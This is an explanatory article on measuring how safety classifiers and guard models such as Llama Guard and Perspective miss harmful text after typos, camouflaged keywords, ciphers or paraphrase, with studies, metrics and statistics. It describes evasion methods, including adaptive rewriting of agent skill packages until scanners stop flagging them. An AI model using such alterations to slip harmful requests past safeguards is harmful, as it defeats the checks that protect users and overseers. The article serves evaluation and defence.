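# Testing safety text classifiers with altered text: character changes, encodings and paraphrase

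## What safety text classifiers do, and why altered text is used to test them

A safety classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Online platforms run classifiers on comments and posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. To measure how reliable a classifier is, evaluators take harmful texts that it already catches, change the spelling, encoding or wording, and count how many it now misses. The idea comes from the fight against spam email, and the reason for it is largely unchanged. A program can interpret a text quite differently from a human reader.

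### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest safety classifier is a list of forbidden words, usually extended with patterns that each match several spellings, such as "color" and "colour". A list is fast, and anybody can see why it flagged a text, but it catches only the words and spellings its makers thought of. Lee and Ng's *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* gives twelve examples of disguised words from real spam. A tool that writes patterns for the spam filter SpamAssassin failed on six of them.

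Small trained classifiers learn from examples instead. Developers supply thousands of texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. These programs range in size from fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers and averages them over the sentence, to BERT, a twelve-layer neural network that also takes account of how the words relate to each other. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained both on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. BERT scored 83.4 and fastText 71.4 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of offensive comments caught with the share of flagged comments that were offensive. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a "toxicity" score for a short comment, also belongs in this group.

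A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to check the prompts sent to another model and that model's replies. It is much larger than BERT, often with between one and nine billion parameters, and its input includes a written content policy. Meta's Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of all guard model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face up to February 2025, according to *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre (JRC) study of 15 models.

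Finally, an operator can ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, compared Perspective with GPT-3 used in this way, and users of the forum software Discourse have discussed replacing their Perspective plugin with general models. This method takes no training, but the results depend heavily on how the request is worded. Mistral 7B, a small general model, missed 13 of 100 harmful prompts when Bassani and Sanchez gave it one set of instructions and only 2 when they gave it instructions written for a guard model.

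Where a classifier is used depends partly on cost. Platforms with a huge stream of posts tend to use lists and small classifiers. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Guard models usually check the prompt before a chatbot receives it or the reply after the chatbot writes it. Many of those that check replies also receive the prompt, with an instruction to judge only the reply. A general model can do any of these jobs at a higher price per text, and many operators combine several classifiers in a layered pipeline. A person may also make the final decision. In 2017 the New York Times planned to have Perspective screen its comments first and flag the abusive ones for human moderators.

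### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most trained classifiers return a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold at which a text counts as "harmful". Suppose an operator runs a classifier at a threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
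| Harmless texts | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier labels harmless, here 10 out of 100, or 10%, which leaves a detection rate of 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. If the operator raises the threshold, the classifier flags fewer texts, both harmful and harmless, so false alarms might fall to 5 while misses rise to 25. The threshold therefore sets both rates, and engineers call the pair the operating point. A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a classifier that flags every text has a miss rate of 0%.

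Accuracy alone does not show this. The classifier in the table is right 97.2% of the time, but a program that flags nothing would be right 90% of the time. Fawcett called accuracy misleading for this reason in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on the gap between laboratory tests and real mailboxes. He also noted that the mix of texts changes. In one mailbox, the daily share of spam moved between 32% and 90% within a month. Such changes can greatly affect the people who review flagged texts. If only 10 texts in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier above would catch 9 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, with its detection and false alarm rates unchanged.

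Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on what the classifier is used for. Spam researchers mostly worried about false alarms, because losing a legitimate email can do more harm than receiving an unwanted advertisement. One early filter labelled a message as spam only when the estimated probability exceeded 0.999. For a classifier that screens requests for dangerous information, missing a harmful request may well be worse than flagging a harmless one.

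A score also often can't be read as a probability. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers chose thresholds separately for each study and often did not report them.

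### What the classifier works with and what the reader sees

Before a trained classifier can process a text, a tokenizer cuts the text into units called tokens and replaces each with a number. The simplest tokenizers cut at spaces and punctuation, and turn any word outside their vocabulary into a single "unknown" token. If somebody puts spaces between the letters of a word, these tokenizers no longer find the word. Language models, including guard models, use tokenizers whose vocabulary contains common words and many word fragments, and everything else is assembled from the fragments. "Umbrella" may be a single token, while "umbrlela" may become three or four fragments that seldom occurred together in training. The token numbers don't indicate how similar the two words look.

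A person reading the misspelled word "umbrlela" hardly slows down. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) states that a statistical filter works only as long as its tokens are a good approximation of what a person gets from the message. A classifier learns whatever features go along with harm in its training examples, and these may be particular words in their usual spelling. When altered text removes those words but keeps the meaning, a person understands it as well as before, but the classifier no longer has the features it relied on.

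The mismatch can also make a classifier look better than it is. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt several hate speech classifiers and found one that seemed unusually good at not flagging tweets that were merely rude. Its vocabulary was so small that, on average, more than 40% of the words in each sentence were replaced with an "unknown" token, which the classifier had learned to associate with harmless text.

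A classifier's miss matters most when the recipient can understand the altered text. The recipient of a forum post is a person, but the recipient of a prompt is the chatbot behind the classifier, which may be a much stronger model than the classifier. Bassani and Sanchez note that most large language models can understand prompts with typos or simple ciphers, while the guard models in their study could not make sense of enciphered requests. A small guard model in front of a capable chatbot is therefore a concern, because it may miss requests that the chatbot understands. If the recipient cannot understand the altered text either, a miss matters much less, and a test that counts it will exaggerate the classifier's weakness.

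A classifier can change its verdict on reworded text even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard model that judged two polite refusals by a chatbot. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Higher scores mean safer text and the threshold was 0.5, so the model labelled the second refusal harmful. A change of verdict between two texts with the same meaning is called a label flip. People often mistype and rephrase things, and a classifier that flips on a refusal will interrupt ordinary conversations.

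### Mutations, and attacks that add something

A mutation changes the form of a text, is meant to keep its meaning, and adds no content to mislead the classifier. Evaluators call the original the seed text. Character changes include typos, words camouflaged with spaces or digits, and letters swapped for look-alikes from another alphabet. They could turn the seed "The meeting starts at noon" into "The meetnig starts at n00n". Encodings and ciphers rewrite the text in another system of signs. For example, shifting every letter by thirteen places turns "noon" into "abba". Paraphrase and indirect wording keep ordinary spelling but use different words, as in "We begin at twelve."

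Bassani and Sanchez use "adversarial attack" to mean adding material intended to fool the safeguard, such as a fictional frame or an instruction addressed to the model. Spam filters faced both altered words and added text early on. Fawcett described messages with broken-up words and messages that spammers had padded with ordinary vocabulary. Usage varies, and many authors call even a misspelling an "adversarial example" if it lowers a classifier's score.

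The distinction matters because the two results have different explanations. If a classifier catches the seed text but misses the mutation, it most likely failed to recognize the meaning after the form changed. If it misses a text with added content, it may have processed the harmful part correctly but given more weight to the rest. A better tokenizer or a spell checker might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

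### From spam filters to guard models

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of research on deceiving machine learning systems, traces the field back to work on spam filters in 2004. By then, spammers were already evading filters that looked for words typical of spam. They broke those words up with punctuation or with formatting code that the mail program does not display, and the recipient still saw the same word, as *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) recounts. Lee and Ng tried to repair the text before it reached the filter. Their program compared each string with a dictionary of about 45,000 words to find the word the sender had most probably started from, and it restored 796 of 849 disguised words (94%). Rewriting text into a standard form before classification (normalisation) is still one of the main defences.

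Toxicity filters for online comments soon had the same problem. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017) showed that small spelling changes could lower the toxicity scores of Perspective's own sample phrases from 79–91% to 2–20%. The test used nine phrases with hand-picked changes, so it shows that large drops were possible but doesn't measure how often Perspective missed altered text. Perspective was somewhat more robust to random misspellings. The paper also found the opposite error, with phrases still scoring between 65% and 84% after the word "not" was added to turn an insult into its denial.

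It is hard to tell whether Perspective improved afterwards. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since 2017, though it studies negated comments rather than spelling. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so results from different years are not comparable. Nobody will be able to check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service, citing lower demand for a standalone tool.

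Dinan and colleagues trained a BERT classifier, asked crowdworkers to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier passed as safe, and retrained it on the results. They did this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a classifier, but in only 2.6% of those from the first round and 1.2% of those from the third. Negation and figurative language became more common. After three rounds, the retrained classifier had an F1 score of 67.6 on messages written to fool a classifier, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. However, its performance on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. Because the workers wrote new messages instead of altering old ones, the experiment doesn't show whether the form of a text or its content caused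 the classifier's errors.

A fixed set of short, controlled sentences makes that separation easier. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 sentences in 29 "functional tests", each aimed at one ability. The abilities were chosen from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five tests cover spelling variation. On these, two BERT classifiers recognised between 38% and 70% of the hateful sentences and Perspective between 68% and 89%, whereas Perspective exceeded 95% on 11 of the 18 tests for hate. Eleven further tests consist of harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Perspective labelled more than half of these sentences hateful, including 96% of those that negate a hateful statement. Sentences written to be difficult overstate the false alarm rate on everyday text, but together the two results suggest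 that Perspective relied heavily on keywords. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages and adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script.

Röttger and colleagues also caution that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The same is true of guard models, which came into wide use a few years later with the chatbots they protect. Few people had tested how well guard models handle altered text, and as late as 2025 Bassani and Sanchez called their robustness to mutations "largely unexplored". Guard models might have been expected to cope, because they are far larger than the classifiers tested in HateCheck and derive from models that can often read misspelled or encoded text.

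## How a set of altered texts is built and checked

Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 models. Thirteen were guard models: four versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, four of Meta's Llama Guard, two that Nvidia derived from Llama Guard, two of Google's ShieldGemma, and MD-Judge, from an academic group. The other two were Mistral 7B, a general model, with two different sets of instructions. Each model labelled 100 very unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, first as written and then after 14 or 15 kinds of alteration.

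Most tests of this kind follow the same steps. Evaluators choose seed texts and check which ones the classifier catches unaltered. They then mutate these texts, confirm that the meaning is unchanged, apply the same mutations to a control set of harmless texts, and freeze everything before the first run. A mistake at any step can make a classifier look much better or worse than it is.

### Choosing the seed texts

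The unsafe prompts in the JRC study came from *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of 100 English prompts in five areas of harm, designed to reveal clear-cut weaknesses. According to *AEGIS* (2024), which describes Nvidia's versions of Llama Guard, a good safety model should flag close to 100% of them. Blatant seeds are useful because if a classifier catches every one unaltered, any later miss must come from the alteration. But the models in the study missed between 0% and 28% of the unaltered prompts. Bassani and Sanchez kept all 100 prompts for every model and reported the miss rate on unaltered prompts next to the miss rates on altered ones, so readers have to compare them to see the effect of a mutation.

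Evaluators can also discard the seeds that a classifier misses. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did this when testing Perspective, moderation services from the Chinese companies Baidu and Huawei, and two academic models. Perspective caught 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts and 168 of 537 pornographic ones, so its test used only those. Every remaining miss is then a label flip. But each classifier faces different seeds, and one that catches only the crudest texts may get an easier test than one that also catches subtle ones. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over 100,000 texts for testing guard models, avoided this in its robustness test by using only texts that all five models in the comparison caught. This gives every model the same seeds but excludes the texts on which some model was already weak. Keeping all seeds, as in the JRC study, loses no information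 if evaluators also report a separate miss rate for the seeds each model caught.

It matters which classifier filters the seed texts. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) altered toxic comments until three of its own classifiers missed them, then ran the altered texts on four other systems. One of these, Llama Guard, missed 77% of the variants made from Wikipedia comments. But the seeds were comments that those three classifiers had caught. Llama Guard may have missed many of them unaltered, so we can't attribute the whole 77% to the alterations.

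The severity of the seeds also affects the result. Kang and colleagues examined texts based on the EU AI Act, which bans some practices outright, such as subliminal manipulation, and regulates others less strictly. Attacks on guard models succeeded much less often when the text concerned a banned practice, and almost never against WildGuard, a guard model from Allen AI. Kang and colleagues suggest that severe harms are easier to recognise and that developers train less on milder ones. The finding comes from a single subject area, and the attacks added adversarial text to a request instead of changing its form, so mutations may not show the same pattern. Still, very unsafe seeds may lead to low miss rates, and Bassani and Sanchez themselves expect worse results on more deceptive prompts. How close a seed's score is to the threshold also matters. Pinneri and Louizos found that, in four of six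 guard models, paraphrases flipped borderline verdicts more often than other verdicts.

A classifier may have been trained on seeds from a public collection. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on published prompts and on 145 new ones. The model with the highest overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and 33.8% of the new ones, while the accuracy of one of IBM's models was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. Young suspects that some models had trained on the published prompts. But many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research, which probably made them harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. SimpleSafetyTests has been public since 2023, so classifiers may also have trained on the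 JRC seeds.

### Altering the texts

Bassani and Sanchez used four families of mutation. For the first two, they used the Python library KeyBERT to pick out the keywords of each prompt and changed only those, since a typo in a word like "the" would hardly test anything.

| Family | Versions of each prompt | What changes | Example on a harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Nothing | Please water the garden tomorrow |
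| Typos | 5 | One typo in every keyword | Please watet the gatden tomorrow |
| Camouflaged keywords | 6 | Every keyword, in the same way | Please w.a.t.e.r the g.a.r.d.e.n tomorrow |
| Ciphers | 3 | Every letter of the prompt | Cyrnfr jngre gur tneqra gbzbeebj |
| Veiled expressions | 1 | The wording of the whole prompt | The green things outside will be thirsty tomorrow |

The five typo versions delete, insert, replace or swap letters, or mix these errors. Inserted and replacement letters come from neighbouring keys on a US keyboard, so the results resemble real typing mistakes. The camouflage versions drop the vowels, put full stops or spaces between letters, split the word, swap syllables, or use look-alike characters. The ciphers are a 13-place letter shift, Morse code and numeric character codes.

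A program can produce all of these except the veiled expressions. Bassani and Sanchez wrote those by hand because, in their experience, automatic methods often changed what a prompt meant. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that readers found machine-made variants about as natural and grammatical as human ones. That result may not extend to veiled expressions, because the variants only replaced individual words and a euphemism usually requires a new sentence.

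Wang and colleagues based their alterations on ones people make in real messages. Three annotators read 2,000 messages in English and Chinese, found 1,476 of them toxic, and judged that the writers of 121 had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter. The researchers derived eleven kinds of alteration from these examples. One of the eleven surrounds a toxic sentence with harmless ones. This adds content, so it is not a mutation in the sense used here, and its results belong in a separate column.

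### Checking that the meaning survived

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls a variant valid if it keeps the label of the original. In a safety test, a variant of a harmful text must therefore still be harmful. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 100 variants, but 10 of those 20 have lost their harmful meaning. The measured miss rate is 20%, but the classifier was right about those 10, so the true rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. Unreadable variants inflate the rate similarly.

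Invalid variants are common when software looks for any change that alters a classifier's verdict, since changing the meaning is an easy way to do that. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) cites AdvGLUE, a widely used benchmark for language models, where around 90% of the automatically generated variants either changed the meaning or left annotators in disagreement. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes altering statements to mislead fact-checking classifiers. The automatic scores for similarity of meaning differed greatly from a manual check, which found that only 11% of the variants kept their meaning. One variant changed "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". Neither project concerned safety classifiers, and simple typos should keep the meaning much more often because they aren't chosen to change the verdict.

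Different mutations need different checks. A program can decode a cipher and compare the result with the seed, which is more reliable than asking people, because few can read Morse code. Misspelled and camouflaged text needs human readers, who shouldn't see the original first because it makes the garbled copy easy to read. Wang and colleagues therefore showed two annotators one sentence at a time in shuffled order. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 1,100 variants averaged 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. An average can hide a few bad variants. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, which deals with Tibetan script, describes a stricter process in which software screens the variants first and only those that every annotator rates 4 or 5 stay in the set. For veiled expressions, readers have to decide whether a hint still conveys the original request. Bassani and Sanchez report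 no check of their veiled prompts by independent readers.

Human checks are slow, so large projects use a judging model, which is a classifier or language model that labels each variant as still harmful or not. Zhu and colleagues started with 936,742 variants from 25 automatic methods. Removing duplicates left 475,248, and filters for poor grammar and unnatural text left 401,782. The 264,672 that two models both labeled as still toxic became the TaeBench dataset. People also checked a sample of 200 from each stage. They considered 88.5% of the raw variants toxic, 88.0% of those that reached the last filter, and 94.2% of the final set, so about one in seventeen of the final variants was still invalid.

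These samples also imply that roughly three quarters of the variants removed by the last filter were still toxic. A judging model is itself a safety classifier, so it rejects variants whose harm it fails to recognise, and other classifiers may well miss the same ones. Filtering this way makes a set cleaner but probably also easier, so the measured miss rates may be too low.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judging models with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell to near chance under attack conditions. The models judged chatbot replies, not altered prompts, and another judge had already marked every reply in the set as harmful, which probably left a large share of difficult cases. Judging models may still be useful for checking variants, but high agreement with people on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that they can handle altered text, so people should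 check at least a sample.

### The control set and the frozen suite

Bassani and Sanchez included the 100 safe prompts to find out whether a model recognises harm in altered text or flags anything misspelled. They applied the same typos, camouflage and ciphers to the safe prompts as to the unsafe ones, but included no veiled variants of the safe prompts, so the study can't show whether models also flag harmless hints and euphemisms.

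The topics of a control set also matter, because if the harmful texts are about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking, a classifier can separate them by subject alone. For each unsafe text, Kang and colleagues had a language model write a safe counterpart on the same topic. Bassani and Sanchez don't describe the subjects of their safe prompts.

Once the texts and labels are final, evaluators freeze them, along with the model version, its instructions and the threshold. Otherwise they may be tempted to look at the verdicts and then drop "unfair" variants or add ones likely to succeed, and the miss rate would then reflect those choices. The frozen suite also has to stay out of the classifier's training data. Bassani and Sanchez are withholding their altered prompts until developers have dealt with the weaknesses they found. This helps keep the prompts out of training data but prevents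 other researchers from checking them.

The JRC study has several limits, most of them stated in the paper. All prompts were in English, and only 100 were unsafe, so each unsafe prompt changes a miss rate by one percentage point. The study left out commercial classifiers such as Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service and, for lack of hardware, mainly covered models with up to 10 billion parameters. It also didn't include newer guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. The tests covered only the guard model, so they don't show whether the chatbot behind it would have answered.

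### Fixed suites and adaptive tests

The JRC mutations form a fixed suite, since the texts don't depend on the classifier's verdicts. Suppose a suite contains 14 variants of each of 100 seeds, and the classifier misses at least one variant for 30 of the seeds. The best-of-set miss rate is then 30%. Adding a fifteenth variant of each seed can raise this rate but can't lower it, because the classifier still misses at least one variant of each of those 30 seeds. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of these seeds for which some alteration would get past the classifier.

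The bound holds only if the missed variants are valid. It doesn't apply to the miss rate in everyday use, where most people don't disguise what they write. Bassani and Sanchez, like Röttger and colleagues, warn against taking good results as proof of robustness.

An adaptive test revises its texts in response to the classifier's verdicts and usually finds more misses. Its result is still a lower bound on the number of misses, because the test stops after a certain number of attempts and a more persistent person might succeed later. Adaptive tests also take longer. One method Zhu and colleagues used took about 30 hours to work through 185,000 seeds against a single classifier. Classifiers are also harder to compare this way, because each one is tested on different texts.

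*SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) ran an adaptive test of scanners for "agent skills", which are packages of written instructions and program files that an AI agent loads to perform a task. It added harmful content to harmless packages, so these are not mutations as defined here. For each of 17 skills published by Anthropic, a language model chose suitable categories from a list of 13 types of harm and wrote a harmful version. A rule-based scanner, a commercial scanner and a language model then examined the package. If any of them flagged it, the writing model received the findings and tried again, up to five attempts in all. With three different models as writers, this produced 187 packages.

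The language-model scanner's detection rate dropped after the first revision, from 92.1% to 85.5% on packages written by GPT-5.4, from 84.1% to 73.0% on those by GPT-5.4-mini, and from 41.3% to 27.1% on those by the older GPT-4o-mini. In later rounds the rate sometimes levelled off or partly recovered, but it never returned to its initial level. The rule-based scanner's detection rate went up and down, mostly below 20%. Of the final packages, the rule-based scanner detected 2% to 8%, the commercial one 9% to 17%, and GPT-5.4, used as a scanner, 87% to 90%.

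Kim and colleagues suspect that the growing record of earlier findings made the writing model less focused. Refusals may also have contributed, since by the fifth attempt GPT-5.4-mini was refusing to revise 27 of its 63 packages, mostly by returning the first version unchanged. An adaptive test can therefore make a classifier look robust just because the model refuses to revise. The paper also describes no separate check that revised packages would still do harm, so part of the fall may come from packages becoming less harmful.

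### What the test tools automate

Code or data is public for four of these tools, though Kim and colleagues share the harmful packages only on request. The tools automate different parts of the work.

| Tool | Seeds | Alterations | Check on meaning | Revision after a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM | Existing texts, minus those the classifier misses | Eleven kinds, in English and Chinese | Done by people, on a sample | No |
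| TaeBench | Existing comments and tweets | Ready-made variants from 25 methods | Automatic filters, with human samples | Only while the set was being made |
| POLY-GUARD | Written by a language model from over 150 policy documents | Added adversarial text | The original request stays intact | Only while the set was being made |
| SkillMutator | Existing agent skills | Harmful content written by a language model | No separate check described | Yes, up to five attempts |

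MTTM is closest to the JRC design. It alters the texts, runs the classifier and counts the changed verdicts, but it works only with toxic texts, so users have to supply their own control set. TaeBench saves the most computing time because the variants already exist, though they target the weaknesses of the three classifiers used to make them. Zhu and colleagues describe their automatic methods as combinations of four parts: a goal, a way of changing the text, a search strategy, and constraints on how far a variant may differ from its seed. By replacing only the goal, they could start from harmless texts and look for changes that cause false alarms. This search produced 102,667 raw variants, far fewer than the search for misses. POLY-GUARD is the most useful source of matching harmful and harmless seeds, but users have to add any typos or ciphers with another tool.

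## How the results are scored

After running a frozen suite, evaluators have a verdict on each seed text and each of its variants. They can summarise these verdicts in several ways, and two measures can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. A score also depends on the number of texts in the suite, how the evaluators chose the threshold, and whether the classifier was trained on similar texts.

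### Comparing each variant with its seed

For any one mutation, each harmful seed falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented for a suite of n = 100 seeds.

| | Altered text caught | Altered text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text caught | a = 70 | b = 18 |
| Unaltered text missed | c = 4 | d = 8 |

The common measures combine these four counts in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
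|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on unaltered text | (c + d) / n | 12% |
| Miss rate for the mutation | (b + d) / n | 26% |
| Paired drop in the detection rate | (b − c) / n | 14 points |
| Label flip rate | (b + c) / n | 22% |
| Miss rate among seeds caught unaltered | b / (a + b) | 20% |

The miss rate for the mutation includes the 8 seeds that the classifier missed before anyone altered them, so it exaggerates the mutation's effect. A low miss rate also proves little without the false alarm rate on the control set. If a test counts a chatbot's refusal as a catch, the miss rate also depends on how the test recognises refusals.

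The paired drop excludes the misses a classifier already made on unaltered text. In the JRC study, when every keyword had one letter replaced, ShieldGemma 9B missed 43% of the unsafe prompts and Llama Guard 3 1B missed 23%. On unaltered prompts they had missed 28% and 3%, so the drops were 15 and 20 points. ShieldGemma missed more prompts in both tests, but the typos affected Llama Guard more. Developers can use the drops to measure the effect of typos, but operators choosing between the two classifiers need the miss rates.

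The drop is a net figure, in which newly caught prompts cancel newly missed ones, so the published rates don't show how many prompts flipped between caught and missed. ShieldGemma's drop of 15 points could come from 15 flips, if it missed the same 28 prompts again plus 15 others, or from 71 flips, if it caught all 28 the second time and missed 43 different ones.

Bassani and Sanchez call a drop in detection rate of up to 1 point negligible, a larger drop below 10 points moderate, and a drop of 10 points or more severe. With 100 prompts, a few prompts can change the label. Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate fell by 10 points when letters were missing (severe) and by 8 when letters were swapped (moderate), a difference of two prompts.

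### Flips that correct an error and flips that create one

The label flip rate compares the classifier's labels for the original and altered text, so it can be calculated without knowing the correct label. This makes it convenient for paraphrases and unlabelled texts. However, it counts a change that corrects an error the same as a change that introduces one.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of flip. A "negative" flip turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a "positive" flip does the reverse. For harmful texts, these are groups b and c in the table above. The study examined whether adding harmless documents changes a classifier's verdict in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the user's question before a chatbot answers. Adding documents is not a mutation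 in the sense used here, but evaluators can score altered text in the same way.

The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were given Llama Guard's instructions. Each model judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then together with the five English Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked as most relevant. Adding the passages changed between 3% and 24% of the verdicts, or 10.9% on average. On average, 72% of the changes were from harmful to safe, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

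They repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. The flip rate was similar, around 14%, but only 33% of these flips were negative. In both tests, the documents pushed verdicts towards "safe", causing misses on harmful questions and removing false alarms on harmless ones. The flip rates alone would have made the documents seem about equally damaging in both tests.

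The study also tested the models on chatbot replies. Eight language models wrote 54,179 replies, and each classifier judged every reply with and without the documents in its input. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. Because the replies had no labels, the researchers checked 30 flips per classifier by hand and found that 64% were negative, ranging from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. They conclude that the documents often make classifiers miss harmful replies they had flagged before. But some of the negative flips were new false alarms. When another 50 flips from the harmless questions are included, 127 of 200 were negative and only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so at least 20 of the negative flips went from "safe" to "unsafe".

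Lowering the flip rate doesn't necessarily prevent new errors. When the researchers told the models to ignore any documents, three of the five flipped less often on harmful questions, but the share of flips that were negative rose for four of the five.

### The best of several attempts

The best-of-set miss rate is the share of seeds with at least one missed variant. It measures how often someone who tries every variant in a family would get at least one past the classifier.

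Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard model in the JRC study, missed 1% of the unaltered prompts. It missed 11% with deleted letters, 6% with inserted ones, 13% with replaced ones, 9% with swapped ones and 8% with a mix of these errors. The best-of-set rate must be between 13%, if every prompt missed with another type of error was also missed with replaced letters, and 47%, if no prompt was missed with more than one type.

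If the misses were independent, the chance that a prompt survives all five versions would be the product of the five detection rates:

1 − (0.89 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92) ≈ 0.39

At least one typo version would then succeed on about 39% of the prompts. The observed figure was 20%, so the model tended to miss the same prompts repeatedly. It made 47 misses on 20 prompts, an average of more than two each. Some overlap is expected because all five versions misspell the same keywords, and some prompts may have scored close to the threshold before they were altered. Either way, testing more typos of this sort would probably reveal fewer newly missed prompts than you would predict from the individual miss rates.

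The best-of-set rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each variant independently had an 8% chance of being missed, the rate would be 34% for five variants and 57% for ten. The JRC families contain different numbers of variants, so a fairer comparison of their best-of-set rates would use the same number from each family. Someone who makes one of these typos by accident would get past Llama Guard 3 8B only about 9% of the time, the average of the five miss rates. Bassani and Sanchez calculated best-of-set rates only for unsafe prompts, so there is no matching figure for how often at least one version of a safe prompt causes a false alarm.

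### How much 100 prompts can show

Another 100 prompts of the same sort would probably not produce exactly 20 misses. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a share p of n texts, the two ends of the Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

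For 20 misses in 100 prompts, the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. The formula also works when there are no misses. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe prompt with typos, and its interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 0% at both ends, even though 100 prompts can't show that a classifier never misses.

When two classifiers judge the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree can show which is better. Nvidia's Llama Guard Defensive had a best-of-set miss rate of 24% for typos, four prompts more than Llama Guard 3 8B. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if it missed the same 20 prompts and four others. Even then, if the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor the same model one time in eight. It would take at least six disagreements,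 all favoring the same model, to bring that chance below the customary limit of 5%. With six, it is one in 32.

A gap of five prompts or fewer therefore can't show that one model is better. These two models can't be ranked, and neither can the four Granite Guardian models, whose best-of-set rates for typos lie between 0% and 5%. Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 1B, at 20% and 44%, differ by enough to pass the test even if they missed entirely different prompts. For many gaps between these sizes, readers would need the verdicts on individual prompts to apply the test.

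Adding variants doesn't make up for having too few seeds. Pooling the five typo versions gives 47 misses in 500 texts and an interval from 7% to 12%, which is too narrow because the misses are concentrated on 20 prompts. Evaluators can instead use a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test set with replacement, and each draw should take a seed together with all its variants. They then calculate the miss rate for each sample and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

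The RAG study has even fewer hand-labelled flips. For Llama Guard 3, 10 of 30 were negative, so the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. None of these intervals account for variants that lost their meaning or for seeds that don't resemble what people write.

### One threshold for every test set

Evaluators who choose a new threshold for each test set are using the correct labels of the texts they are about to score. An operator has no labels for incoming messages and has to apply one threshold to all of them. A classifier scored with separate thresholds for typos, ciphers and ordinary text will therefore look better than it would in deployment.

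Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, built an evaluation method around this point. It is for prompt injection detectors, which are classifiers that look for instructions meant to override those of a chatbot's operator. Goehausen and Sousa are not neutral, because they led the development of the detector they evaluate. Constellation Network sells that detector and describes their role in *Why We Built Gate AI*.

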